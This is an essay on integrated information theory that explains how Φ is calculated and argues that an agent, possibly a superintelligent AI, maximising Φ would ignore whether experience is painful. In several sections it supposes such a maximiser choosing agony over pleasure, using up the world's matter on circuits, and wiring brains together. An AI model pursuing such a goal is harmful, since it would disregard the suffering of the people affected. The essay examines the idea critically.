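# Integrated information and suffering: why maximising Φ takes no account of whether experience is good or bad

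## Integrated information, the amount of consciousness, and pleasure and pain

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. It assigns every conscious system a number, Φ (phi), that represents how much experience the system has at a given moment. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a blue sky or have a toothache, and it is absent in dreamless sleep.

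If consciousness comes in amounts, an agent could try to produce as much of it as possible. A Φ-maximiser is an agent, human or artificial, that ranks outcomes only by how much Φ they contain. Pleasure and pain are a problem for such an agent because Φ measures the amount of experience, and a toothache and the sight of a blue sky are both experiences. How serious the problem is depends on what is included when calculating Φ.

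### What the theory claims

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates the basic idea with a digital camera. Each photodiode in the camera responds to light, but the photodiodes do not affect one another. The picture carries information for the person who looks at it, but the array of photodiodes as a whole has no effect on itself. The neurons in a brain do affect one another, and Tononi identifies experience with a system's power to affect itself.

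The current version, IIT 4.0, comes from Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, with Tononi among them. They start from experience itself and not from the brain. Having taken it as certain that experience exists, they list five properties, which they call axioms and hold to be true of every conceivable experience:

- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for the one who has it.
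- Information: it is specific, this experience and no other.
- Integration: it is one whole and does not come apart into separate experiences.
- Exclusion: it is definite, with this content, neither less nor more.
- Composition: it has a structure of distinctions (a bed, a body) and relations between them (the body is on the bed).

They regard the list as complete. The candidates they rejected include space, the flow of time, the sense of self, and affect (the mood that often accompanies an experience). They argue that one can conceive of an experience without any of these, and that people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. On this account, many experiences feel good or bad, but an experience doesn't have to.

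Each axiom then becomes a requirement on the physical world, where to exist means to have causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues call this step an inference to a good explanation rather than a deduction. The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a system specifies upon itself, called its Φ-structure. The amount of experience is Φ, and the quality of the experience is the shape of the structure. Every felt property, such as the spread of a visual scene or the ache of a tooth, must therefore have a counterpart in the structure. Proponents have worked this out for a few properties. They argue that units connected in a grid yield a structure that matches the felt extendedness of space, and that units connected in a one-way chain yield one that matches the felt flow of time.

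### From units to Φ

The calculation begins with a set of units, each of which can be in one of a few states, such as on or off. It also uses a table that gives, for every state an experimenter might put the set in, the probability of each possible next state. The calculation treats units outside the set as a fixed background.

Take a candidate set in its current state s. The first task is to find the next state s′ over which s has the most power, using a measure called intrinsic information:

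ii(s, s′) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability that s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all the states that the set might have been in. The logarithm grows as s raises the probability of s′ above chance, and the factor in front shrinks the result when s leaves other outcomes open. For example, two on–off units have four joint states, each with a chance probability of one quarter in this case. If the current state makes one next state certain, its intrinsic information about that next state is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. If it raises the probability only to one half, the intrinsic information is ½ × log₂ 2 = ½. A similar calculation backwards in time identifies a cause.

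The next step is to test whether the set acts as one thing. One cuts the set into parts, replaces the severed connections with random noise, and calculates how far the probability of the selected state falls. The formula is the same as before, except that the probability after the cut replaces the chance probability and any negative result is set to zero. The cut that counts is the one that does the least damage relative to the most that a cut in that place could do. This gives one value for causes and one for effects, and the smaller is φ_s, the system integrated information. It is zero whenever some part of the set influences the rest but the rest does not influence that part.

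Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φ_s, but the exclusion axiom allows only one of them to be conscious. IIT calls this set a complex, and its φ_s is higher than that of every set it overlaps with. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair of units has a φ_s of 0.17, a single member of the pair has 0.04, and all three units together have 0.13. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is part of the background even though it is connected to the others.

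Much the same procedure applies to every subset of units inside the complex. A subset contributes a distinction if it has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex, and both are consistent with the state that the whole complex specifies. The distinction's strength, φ_d, is again the smaller of the cause and effect values. In the two-unit complex, each unit has its own cause and effect, and so does the pair. When the causes or effects of several distinctions include the same units in the same states, the overlap is a relation. Its strength, φ_r, is calculated by dividing each distinction's φ_d by the number of units that its cause and effect cover, multiplying by the number of units in the overlap, and taking the smallest result. φ_r therefore cannot exceed the smallest φ_d among the distinctions involved.

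All the distinctions and relations of a complex together make up the Φ-structure, and Φ is the sum of their strengths:

Φ = Σ φ_d + Σ φ_r

A structure might have only two distinctions, with no overlap between the cause and effect of either one. The first has a φ_d of 0.6 spread over three units, or 0.2 per unit, and the second has a φ_d of 0.5 spread over two units, or 0.25 per unit. If they share one unit in the same state, the relation between them has a φ_r of 0.2, and Φ is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3.

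Φ and φ_s are easy to confuse. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, in IIT 4.0, the maximum of φ_s identifies which candidate system supports consciousness. Φ is the quantity of consciousness in that system. It is a plain sum of terms that each come from a cut, but no cut of the whole system enters into the total. A Φ-maximiser aims to increase this sum, and φ_s matters to it only because units that do not form a complex have no experience to add.

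Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, analysed a model with 13 on–off units in three levels, loosely based on the visual system. Eight units at the bottom register a pattern at a sensory surface, four above them respond when neighbouring bottom units form a short segment, and one at the top responds when any of the four is active. The researchers disconnected the model from its surroundings, took the state in which every unit is off, and unfolded its structure. They found 115 distinctions, 54,432 relations and a Φ of 404.44.

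That is about 473 relations for every distinction, and the relations can make up most of the total. When the model was reconnected and shown a segment, one of the four detector units accounted for 8.88 of Φ, of which relations supplied 8.79. The same 13 units had a higher Φ in this state than with everything off, so Φ is a property of a system in a particular state and changes from moment to moment. It does not require activity, however. In the 404.44 case, no unit was on, but the units still had causes and effects among themselves.

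Mayner and colleagues state two reservations about these figures. A full unfolding is infeasible to compute even for 13 units, so they computed a representative subset of the distinctions and relations. They also assumed that the 13 units form a complex, without checking the φ_s of every competing set.

### The scientific standing of the theory

IIT is one of the leading and most disputed theories in the neuroscience of consciousness. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic critics. They credit the theory with accounts of felt space and felt time that no other major theory has, but conclude that Φ has no well-defined value for a brain.

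The problem is the table of probabilities that IIT starts from. The table must give the probability of each next state given the present state alone. But as neuroscientists normally model brain activity, what happens next also depends on earlier states, so the table has no unique entries and the formulae give no output. Barrett and his co-authors add that the theory requires a search over every possible way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and that nobody has investigated how to do this. The formulae also assume discrete states, whereas quantities such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane vary continuously. Nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and the 13-unit model is typical of existing calculations.

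Laboratories use other measures in place of Φ, the best known of which is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and it helps clinicians assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues insist that it is a proxy for Φ, as a country's gross domestic product is for its standard of living, and not an approximation. An approximation has a bound on its error, but no formula connects the index to Φ. The results fit IIT, but also weaker versions of it and arguably some rival theories. They are decent evidence that integrated and varied activity goes with being conscious, but they do not show that the sum of φ values is the amount of consciousness.

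Barrett's group also doubts that last equation for other reasons. A value of Φ describes a single moment, and they would prefer several measures over time: the mean of Φ, the variation in the contents of experience, and the complexity of the structures. Even with these, they find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering. Other critics, publishing as IIT-Concerned in 2025, object that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists essentially everywhere. Barrett and his co-authors agree that it does, but do not think this is a problem. Albantakis and colleagues describe IIT as work in progress.

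Statements about the Φ of a happy or suffering person are therefore conditional on someone repairing the mathematics so that a person has a Φ at all, and on the repaired theory keeping its present form.

### Valence

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, ranging from agony through neutral to bliss. Pain has negative valence even when it is useful, as when it makes someone snatch their hand from a hot stove.

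It has both a direction and a strength, and intensity is a word for strength alone. Agony and ecstasy may be equally intense and are opposite in valence. A blinding light or a very loud tone can be intense with hardly any valence. (Barrett and colleagues suggest the mean of Φ over time as a way to make "intensity" precise, which is a different use of the word and one that likewise carries no direction.)

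Even before we apply any theory, how much consciousness someone has is a separate question from how good or bad their experience is. A traveller looking out over a crowded market experiences many distinct things in relation to one another, and may not feel particularly good or bad. A patient half awake with a migraine may be aware of little besides the pain, and feel dreadful. In ordinary terms, the patient has less experience than the traveller, but it is worse. Nobody can calculate Φ for either of them, so these examples prove nothing about their Φ values.

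IIT leaves room for valence among the contents of experience. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism* lists affects alongside colours, shapes and thoughts as examples of distinctions, and gives an alarm that is both noisy and displeasing as an example of a relation. If experience is identical to a Φ-structure, the alarm's unpleasantness must be somewhere in that structure, and proponents of the theory have tried to say where pain is. But the formalism measures causal power and irreducibility, and has no separate quantity for unpleasantness.

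### Consciousness as something to maximise

The physicist Max Tegmark, who knew Tononi's theory well, discusses the amount of consciousness as a possible goal in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), he had called Tononi's argument compelling but thought the theory left many questions unanswered and needed a grounding in fundamental physics. In the later essay, he asks what final goal one could give a superintelligent machine that would stay well defined however much the machine came to understand. He imagines a machine told to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, which then discovers that souls do not exist. Goals that refer only to physical quantities avoid this problem, so he looks for such quantities.

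He dismisses entropy at once, since its maximum is a uniform universe in which nothing changes. He then lists five other quantities that a machine could try to maximise and that seem likely to have rigorous definitions in terms of arrangements of particles: the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*; "causal entropy", a stand-in for the number of future opportunities; the machine's ability to predict the future; the computational capacity of the universe; and the amount of consciousness in the universe. He notes Tononi's argument that this last quantity corresponds to integrated information.

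Tegmark endorses none of these goals, including the last. He grants that consciousness has a special claim, because a universe without it has no meaning on most reasonable definitions of meaning. But he calls maximising consciousness "overly simplistic", and asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than nine billion happy ones. He concludes that nobody has yet identified a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

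His question about the ten billion is about whether the goal is desirable, while the criticism from Barrett and colleagues is about whether it can be defined, and definability was the reason the goal was on the list. Tegmark cited a 2008 version of IIT. The mathematics has changed a good deal since then, but the current version still gives no value of Φ for a human brain, let alone for a universe.

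So the essay that names the goal also rejects it. IIT is a theory of what experience is, and its axioms and postulates don't imply that anyone should bring about more of it. One can also believe that conscious existence has some worth in itself without ranking outcomes by Φ alone. The Φ-maximiser is best understood as a thought experiment about an agent whose only goal is to maximise Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness.

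## Why Φ cannot tell a good experience from a bad one

A Φ-maximiser has only one number, Φ, by which to judge each experience. The definition of Φ gives no reason to expect that pleasures and pains always have different values, so the agent may not be able to learn which values go with pleasure.

### A sum without negative terms

Φ is the total strength of the distinctions and relations in a Φ-structure. Albantakis and colleagues include a distinction only if its φ_d is greater than zero, and they set the same condition for relations. The formula only adds these values, so any complex with at least one distinction has a positive Φ, and each distinction or relation makes the total larger.

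Inhibition makes neurons less likely to fire, but it contributes to φ in the same way as excitation does, without a minus sign. φ depends on how far a cut lowers the probability of a particular state, and "off" is a state just as "on" is. A unit that inhibits its neighbour raises the probability that the neighbour will be off, so cutting the connection lowers that probability.

Some measures proposed for estimating integrated information from neural recordings gave negative values. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) lists this among their faults, because integrated information should never be negative, and proposes a replacement that never goes below zero. A negative value meant that the measure was wrong, not that the brain was having a bad experience.

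Zero also means something different for Φ than for valence. An experience with zero valence feels neither good nor bad, and other experiences can be better or worse. Φ cannot be negative. The philosopher Adam Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, summarises the theory as saying that a system is conscious when its Φ is above zero. A Φ of zero therefore means no experience, while a neutral experience has a positive Φ, possibly a very large one. Tononi, the theory's founder, and his fellow neuroscientist Boly write in a forthcoming overview, *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, that even an experience of pure darkness and silence must have an immensely rich structure.

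The fact that Φ is never negative does not by itself show that it cannot tell good experiences from bad ones. Temperature in kelvins is never negative either, yet it is a good guide to whether water is frozen, because at ordinary pressure water freezes at about 273 kelvins. Φ could be a guide to valence in the same way if, say, every experience with a Φ below 300 were unpleasant and every experience above 300 were pleasant. Showing that it cannot be such a guide requires a good experience and a bad one with the same Φ.

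### Two experiences with a Φ of 400

Suppose that valence runs from −10 for the worst agony to +10 for the greatest bliss. Nobody has such a scale, and the numbers are invented. A pleasant morning has a valence of +5 and a morning of nausea has a valence of −5, but both have a Φ of 400. A third experience, an agony, has a valence of −9 and a Φ of 401.

| Experience | Valence | Φ | Φ² | log₁₀ Φ | 1,000 − Φ |
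|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant morning | +5 | 400 | 160,000 | 2.602 | 600 |
| Nausea | −5 | 400 | 160,000 | 2.602 | 600 |
| Agony | −9 | 401 | 160,801 | 2.603 | 599 |

The pleasant morning and the nausea both have a Φ of 400, so every function of Φ, not only the three in the table, gives them the same value. An agent that scores experiences by Φ, or by anything calculated from Φ alone, is therefore indifferent between them.

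The agony is the worst of the three experiences but has the highest Φ. A Φ-maximiser that could produce only one of them would choose the agony over the pleasant morning for a gain of a quarter of one per cent in Φ. Squaring Φ or taking its logarithm does not change the order. Reversing the scale, as in the last column, puts the agony last, but only because its Φ happens to be the highest. An agony with a Φ of 399 would come first on the reversed scale.

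The agent could break the tie with other information, such as what each person says about how they feel, but it would then no longer be ranking outcomes only by Φ.

### Whether equal Φ can go with unequal valence

The example assumes that two experiences can have the same Φ and different valences. Someone who denies this has to hold that Φ determines valence, so that all experiences with a Φ of 400 feel equally good or bad.

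There is some reason to doubt that, because Φ is a sum, and many different lists of numbers have the same sum. The small structure in the previous section had a Φ of 1.3, part of which came from a relation. A structure with distinctions of 0.7 and 0.6 and no relations also has a Φ of 1.3. IIT identifies an experience with its structure, so these would be two different experiences with the same amount of consciousness. This does not show that they differ in valence. But if experiences with the same Φ can differ in quality, and valence is one of the qualities, anyone who thinks that valence is an exception needs to explain why.

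Albantakis and colleagues give a related example with φ_s, the number used to identify a complex. They compared three circuits, each with three units, that could all operate a tollbooth gate that opens after eight coins. Two of the circuits had a φ_s of 2 but specified completely different sets of distinctions. This illustrates that a single summary number can be the same for different structures, although the two circuits' Φ values were far apart, at 21.01 and 3.64.

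Everyday experience also counts against the idea that Φ fixes valence. Both pleasures and pains can be simple, like a sweet taste or a stubbed toe, or elaborate, like joy at a wedding or grief at a funeral. If Φ fixed valence, no pleasure could have the same Φ as any pain, and nothing in IIT would explain why.

A Φ-maximiser will prefer a bad experience to a good one whenever the bad one has a higher Φ, as the agony does in the table. This is true even if, as a critic could object, exact ties never happen. Φ is a sum over an enormous number of terms, so perhaps no two human experiences have ever had exactly the same total. Some function would then take each value of Φ to the right valence, but it might jump from bliss at 400.001 to agony at 400.002 and back again, and nobody could write it down without already knowing the valence of every experience.

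Nobody has compared the Φ of a real good experience with that of a real bad one, and nobody can yet. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) found three ways in which the 2014 version of Φ lacks a definite value for physical systems in general. The current version still has no definite value for a brain. The theory also lacks an account of pain in terms of causes and effects, and Tononi and Boly consider it premature to attempt one. Φ has no sign by definition, so that claim needs no experiment. The form of the theory and ordinary judgements about pleasure and pain give good reasons to think that a bad experience can have as much Φ as a good one, or more, but nobody has confirmed this by measurement.

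### Valence as an accidental property

The axioms help explain why the calculation does not give an experience a positive or negative sign. Each of the five gives rise to a step in computing Φ, but none of them concerns how good or bad an experience feels, so there is no step at which valence could enter.

Tononi and Boly divide the properties of experience into essential and accidental ones. The essential properties are those in the axioms. All others are accidental in the philosophical sense that an experience may have them or lack them, however important they are. For example, they can easily conceive of experiences that contain no people, no sounds or no pains. They admit that an experience free of all emotion is a bit harder to conceive of, but they think one can both conceive of it and have it.

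On this view, valence is like colour. Some experiences contain blue and others don't, so blueness is accidental, and Φ doesn't show whether an experience contains any. Φ was never meant to describe what an experience is like, so it leaves out pleasure and pain along with other qualities such as colour. Leaving out valence matters more when an agent maximises Φ, because the agent will be indifferent to whether a world is happy or miserable, which is harmful in a way that indifference to whether it is blue or red is not.

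Some will object that valence is essential to experience. Perhaps every experience feels at least slightly good or bad, and people who report a neutral state have overlooked a faint mood. This view fits affect-first theories, which take feeling to be the basic form of consciousness. The case that valence is accidental relies on what people can imagine and on what they report from dreams, meditation and drugs, neither of which is decisive. For example, someone who reports a vivid experience of empty space may have felt serene without thinking to mention it.

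If the objection is correct and all experience has a valence, then affect passes IIT's own test for an axiom, and the theory's list of five is missing one. But maximising Φ would still not favour good experiences over bad ones, because Φ would remain a sum of positive terms whatever the valence of each experience.

A property can belong to every experience without its value being recoverable from Φ. The existing information axiom, for example, holds that every experience is specific, yet a Φ of 400 does not identify which experience it is. Similarly, all three experiences in the table have a valence, but Φ does not distinguish the first two.

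To distinguish good experiences from bad ones, integrated information theory would need a new formula in which some terms can be negative, and a way of deciding which. Adding an axiom would not be enough. The new formula might be an improvement, but it would measure a different quantity from Φ.

### The number and the structure

In the mathematics of IIT, Φ only partly describes an experience. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, make the division between amount and quality explicit. Their general definition of an integrated information theory covers IIT 3.0 (2014) and a quantum version. They do not cover the later IIT 4.0.

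Kleiner and Tull treat the possible experiences of a system as the members of a space. Every experience e has an intensity, written ‖e‖, which is zero or a positive number. Any two experiences have a distance between them, which is also zero or positive. One can also multiply an experience by any non-negative number r, and the result is an experience with r times the intensity. With these ingredients they define the quantity and the quality of an experience as follows:

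quantity: Φ = ‖e‖

quality: ê = e / ‖e‖

The expression ‖e‖ is called a norm, and it works like the length of an arrow. Dividing e by its norm, when the norm is not zero, gives ê, an arrow of length 1 that points in the same direction. Length and direction together determine the original arrow, but length alone does not. For example, you can't distinguish a 400-metre arrow pointing north from one pointing south by measuring their lengths. If the amount of an experience does not determine its valence, then the valence must depend at least partly on ê, which an agent discards if it records only ‖e‖.

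Kleiner and Tull's space of experiences has no multiplication by −1, so it has no operation that turns a pleasure into an equal and opposite pain. Adding one would not give Φ a sign, because Φ is like the length of an arrow, which stays the same when the arrow is reversed.

The distance between experiences does depend on their quality. The basic spaces of IIT 3.0 consist of pairs (x, r), where r is the intensity and x is everything else, and the distance between (x, r) and (y, s) is r times the distance between x and y. If x and y are 0.5 apart and both intensities are 400, the distance is 200. So two experiences with equal Φ can be far apart. But the distance is the same in both directions here and does not show which experience is better.

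In IIT 3.0, Φ is calculated differently, by finding the cut through the whole system that changes the experience least. When Kleiner and Tull combine several components into one experience, they also take the highest intensity among them rather than the sum. Their definitions therefore don't carry over exactly to IIT 4.0. The newer version still pairs a quality with a non-negative amount, but the quality is now the complete Φ-structure, including its strengths, and Φ is only the sum of those strengths. Φ can therefore be calculated from the structure, but the structure can't be worked out from Φ alone.

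A criticism of Φ is not automatically a criticism of IIT. Pautz (2018) describes the theory as primarily about the level or amount of consciousness, which Φ is meant to measure. But its proponents also claim to account for the quality of experience, and Tononi and Boly explicitly include emotions among the qualities that the Φ-structure must explain. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) describes each content of an experience as a smaller structure within the whole. If that is right, the unpleasantness of a toothache is somewhere in the structure, even though Φ, the total, does not capture it.

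Pain adds to Φ, which makes the omission worse. The part of the structure that corresponds to a pain consists of distinctions and relations like any other part, and all of them have positive strengths. In a Φ-structure with a total of 400, for example, a pain might contribute 10. Tononi and Boly also expect the degree to which a content is present in an experience to match the degree to which its part of the structure exists, so a pain that is more fully present could account for more of Φ.

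Removing the pain would not necessarily leave 390, because relief changes the state of the system, and a small change of state can alter many distinctions and relations at once. Albantakis and colleagues found that switching off one unit in a five-unit network with a Φ of 10.79 raised Φ somewhat, mainly because the number of relations rose. Relief from pain might raise Φ or lower it. A Φ-maximiser would favour relief in the first case and oppose it in the second, solely because of the change in Φ.

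An agent with access to the entire Φ-structure would be better placed to tell good experiences from bad ones, but it would also need a rule for recognising which parts are pleasant or unpleasant, and how strongly. IIT implies that there are facts for such a rule to capture, since it locates every quality of experience in the structure. Tononi and Boly have so far offered only a conjecture about which parts of the structure correspond to the badness of pain.

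## What maximising Φ would produce

A Φ-maximiser takes no account of whether an experience is pleasant or painful, so how much pain it would cause depends on which arrangements of matter have the most Φ. It would fill the world with brains in agony if those had the most, but if large, regular electronic circuits had more, it would fill the world with those instead, and there might be little pain.

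### How Φ grows with size

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, calculated how large the components of Φ can be in a system of N on–off units. Each non-empty subset of units can contribute a distinction, so there can be up to 2^N − 1 distinctions. Each non-empty set of distinctions can share a relation, so there can be up to 2^(2^N − 1) − 1 relations. (This includes sets of one, because a distinction's cause can overlap with its own effect.) They also give an upper bound of N(N − 1) for φ_s, the number that identifies a complex.

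| Units | Possible distinctions | Possible relations | Highest possible φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 127 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 20 |
| 8 | 255 | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ | 56 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 90 |

Adding a unit to a system squares the number of possible relations and then roughly doubles it. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰, and a system of ten units has far more possible relations than that.

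Φ is a sum of strengths, so it depends on how large they are as well as how many there are. The φ_d of a distinction cannot exceed the number of possible connections between its subset and the units that make up its cause or effect. For a pair of units with an effect on three units, the limit is 6. If every distinction in a system of N units reached its limit, the φ_d values would add up to (N²/2) × 2^N, or 51,200 for ten units.

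No system with more than one unit can achieve this, because increasing what the parts contribute can reduce what the whole contributes. If each unit fully determines its own next state, a pair of units has no effect beyond the separate effects of its members. Cutting the pair apart then makes no difference, so the pair contributes nothing, and neither does any larger subset. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated a lower ceiling that allows for some of this trade-off. It grows roughly as 2^N, and they suspect but have not proved that it holds for every system.

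Relations are so numerous that the upper bound on their total strength grows as N² × 2^(2^N). Φ can therefore become enormous while φ_s stays modest.

Ordinary systems fall far below the upper bound. The 13-unit visual model that Mayner and colleagues analysed had a Φ of about 404, on a partial calculation, although the number of possible relations among 13 units has 2,466 digits. But Zaeemzadeh and Tononi designed small systems to have strong distinctions, and the systems' totals for both distinctions and relations came close to the tighter upper bound, so the growth is not only a result of loose bounds.

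Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's results also suggest that an agent maximising Φ should build densely connected systems, because causes and effects must cover many units to overlap often. Distinctions of the same size should be equally strong, since the weakest one limits each relation and any extra strength in the others is wasted. A regular grid can provide this uniformity, unlike random wiring. They conclude that densely connected, grid-like systems are the best candidates for a high Φ.

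A design that is optimal in one state may be far from optimal in the next, so the agent would want each system to stay in its best state. Because Φ describes a single moment, the agent would lose nothing if the system never changed again. The highest totals also came from systems whose next state was certain, though this result may be out of date. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, treat some indeterminism as essential, because a system can exist for itself only if alternative states are open to it.

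### One large complex or many small ones

IIT's exclusion rule does not allow complexes to share units, so an agent with a fixed stock of units has to decide how to divide them. Ten units could form one complex of ten or two complexes of five. The two smaller complexes could have up to about 4.3 billion relations between them, while the larger one could have up to about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Even a billion separate five-unit complexes have fewer possible relations than one six-unit complex.

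If Φ in real systems follows its upper bounds even loosely, the agent should put all its resources into one complex, or into as few as physics allows. Signals take time to travel and wires take up space, so beyond some size a system presumably stops acting as a whole, though nobody has calculated that size.

High Φ requires more than a large number of units. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can lose it and remain conscious. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the way it is wired, with many separate modules that mostly pass signals in one direction. A large set of units with a weak link breaks up into smaller complexes with a higher φ_s. The designs with near-maximal totals might also break up, because Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated the totals without requiring the systems to be complexes. An agent maximising Φ would have to give the whole system a high φ_s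 before any of its Φ counted.

The exclusion rule also applies to people. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of a workshop whose members communicate so obsessively that the group becomes more integrated than any individual. According to the theory, the group would then become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, deny that any group of individuals is conscious at present, and conversation connects people far more weakly than wiring connects the parts of a brain. But an agent maximising Φ would have a reason to wire brains together, if it could, whenever the merged complex had more Φ than the separate people had in total. The outcome with the most Φ might then contain only one conscious subject.

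### Aaronson, Tononi and the conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view of high-Φ systems in 2014 and took it as a reason to reject the theory. After Max Tegmark challenged him to support his doubts about IIT with a calculation, Aaronson published one in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

Aaronson used an older definition of Φ. To calculate it, one divides a system's variables into two groups, A and B, sets A at random while holding B fixed, and measures how much B's next state varies as a result. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. Φ is the sum for the division with the lowest ratio of this sum to the size of the smaller group. It is high when every reasonable way of splitting the system leaves two parts that strongly affect each other.

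His example was a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed table of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors on CDs and DVDs, use the same operation. Every number in the output depends on every number in the input, so the list cannot be divided into two groups that don't affect each other.

With the original table, all divisions tied for the minimum and Φ had no definite value. Aaronson therefore kept half of the table's rows and repeated each of them, which left one division as the clear minimum. Φ was then

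Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

where p is the number of values that each variable can take. This is half of all the information in the system. With n at about 10¹⁴, he argued, Φ would exceed any plausible upper bound for a human brain. He also noticed that repeating the rows had given him a large Φ by making the system less integrated in any intuitive sense, and he took this as a sign that the definition was not robust.

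Aaronson thought that a real device, built from logic gates with only a few wires each, could have almost as high a Φ as the abstract calculation. The gates can be arranged in an expander graph, where every group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other (up to the size of the whole side), even if each gate has only three wires. They can all be XOR gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1. He did not calculate Φ for this network but was confident that it could be made large. Since the network does nothing that anyone would call thinking, he concluded that a high Φ cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

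Another reply is that his system only turns inputs into outputs, and systems without feedback have a φ_s of zero under IIT. He proposed feeding the output back in as the next input, and expected the integrated information to stay the same.

In a 14-page response to Aaronson, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates is conscious. He added that an ordinary two-dimensional grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Aaronson estimates that Φ is about √n for a square grid of n gates, could approach n for an expander, and stays close to zero for a single line of any length. A grid of a million gates would therefore have a Φ of about 1,000. These figures use the old definition and cannot be compared with the ceilings above, but in both calculations regular networks of simple parts can have a high Φ.

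The two men disagreed about what follows from this. Aaronson holds that a theory of consciousness must get the clear cases right before anyone trusts it on the difficult ones. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. He considers a person clearly conscious and a wall clearly not.

Tononi replied that people once thought it was common sense that the Sun went round the Earth, and that a theory should be tested against established facts about the brain. His example was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion but contributes almost nothing to our consciousness. Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own. If common sense is enough to rule that out, he argued, it should also be enough to rule out a conscious grid. I do not see a good answer to this in the parts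 of Tononi's reply that Aaronson quotes.

The objection concerns the evidence for IIT. Tononi and Aaronson still agree that the theory implies the grid is conscious, so a Φ-maximiser would build much the same thing whoever is right. The result would be a great deal of experience if Tononi is right, but if Aaronson is right, the agent would have used up the world's matter on circuits that experience nothing, leaving no pleasure or pain anywhere.

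### What a grid might experience

Tononi defended the claim that the grid is conscious by describing what it is like to look at a blank screen. The screen seems empty, but the viewer is aware of many locations, their relative positions and the distances between them. Aaronson objected that the experience of seeing a wall doesn't show that a wall has experiences. He also pointed out that a rope looks like an ordered row of points, yet a row of gates was not conscious according to Tononi's theory.

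Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, later turned the blank screen into a detailed account. They describe experienced space as a canvas of spots of every size, with four properties:

- Every spot overlaps itself.
- For any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the area they share is also a spot.
- For any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the area they cover together is also a spot.
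- Every spot includes other spots or lies within a larger one.

Haun and Tononi then looked for these properties in the distinctions and relations of a grid. Their model was a row of eight units, all of them off, each of which affected itself and its immediate neighbours. Of the 255 possible subsets, 133 contributed a distinction and the other 122 reduced to their parts. For example, two neighbouring units had an irreducible effect of 0.081 and an irreducible cause of 0.052, so the strength of their distinction was the smaller value, 0.052. They used a row to keep the calculation manageable and expect the results to extend to two-dimensional grids like those in the visual cortex.

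According to integrated information theory, a bright dot on a dark screen appears at a spot that was already part of the experience. Experienced space has as many spots when it is empty as when it is crowded, so a grid could have a rich experience with nothing in it. The grid would not have to do anything either. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) simulated two small networks that turned an eye towards a dot. One had sideways connections between the seven units of its middle layer and the other did not. Their median performance over 2,000 simulations was indistinguishable, but only the network with sideways connections had the structure of experienced space.

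In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) match different kinds of wiring to different kinds of content. Two-dimensional grids correspond to space, one-way rows to the flow of time, branching trees to objects, and small, tightly connected groups to qualities such as colours and smells. They regard the account of colours and smells as a proof of concept. If the scheme is right, a system that is just a grid would experience only extended space, with no colour, passing time or thoughts.

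This suggests that the optimum for a Φ-maximiser could be a vast, neutral experience. Haun and Tononi do not make that claim, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that purely spatial experience has no valence, although endless empty space might feel serene or desolate.

The other assumption is that the system with the most Φ would resemble the grids in these models. In a spatial grid, a subset of units has its cause and its effect over the same units, which is why a spot overlaps itself. But Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's upper bound for relations is much higher when causes extend over the whole system. A Φ-maximiser would therefore have a reason to add connections beyond those in a spatial grid, and nobody has described what the resulting system would experience. It might contain the tightly connected groups that Grasso and his co-authors associate with colours and smells, and its experience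 might include something unpleasant.

### Why conventional computers would not serve

Even if a grid of logic gates can be conscious, IIT's proponents deny that a computer, which contains billions of such gates, would be. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

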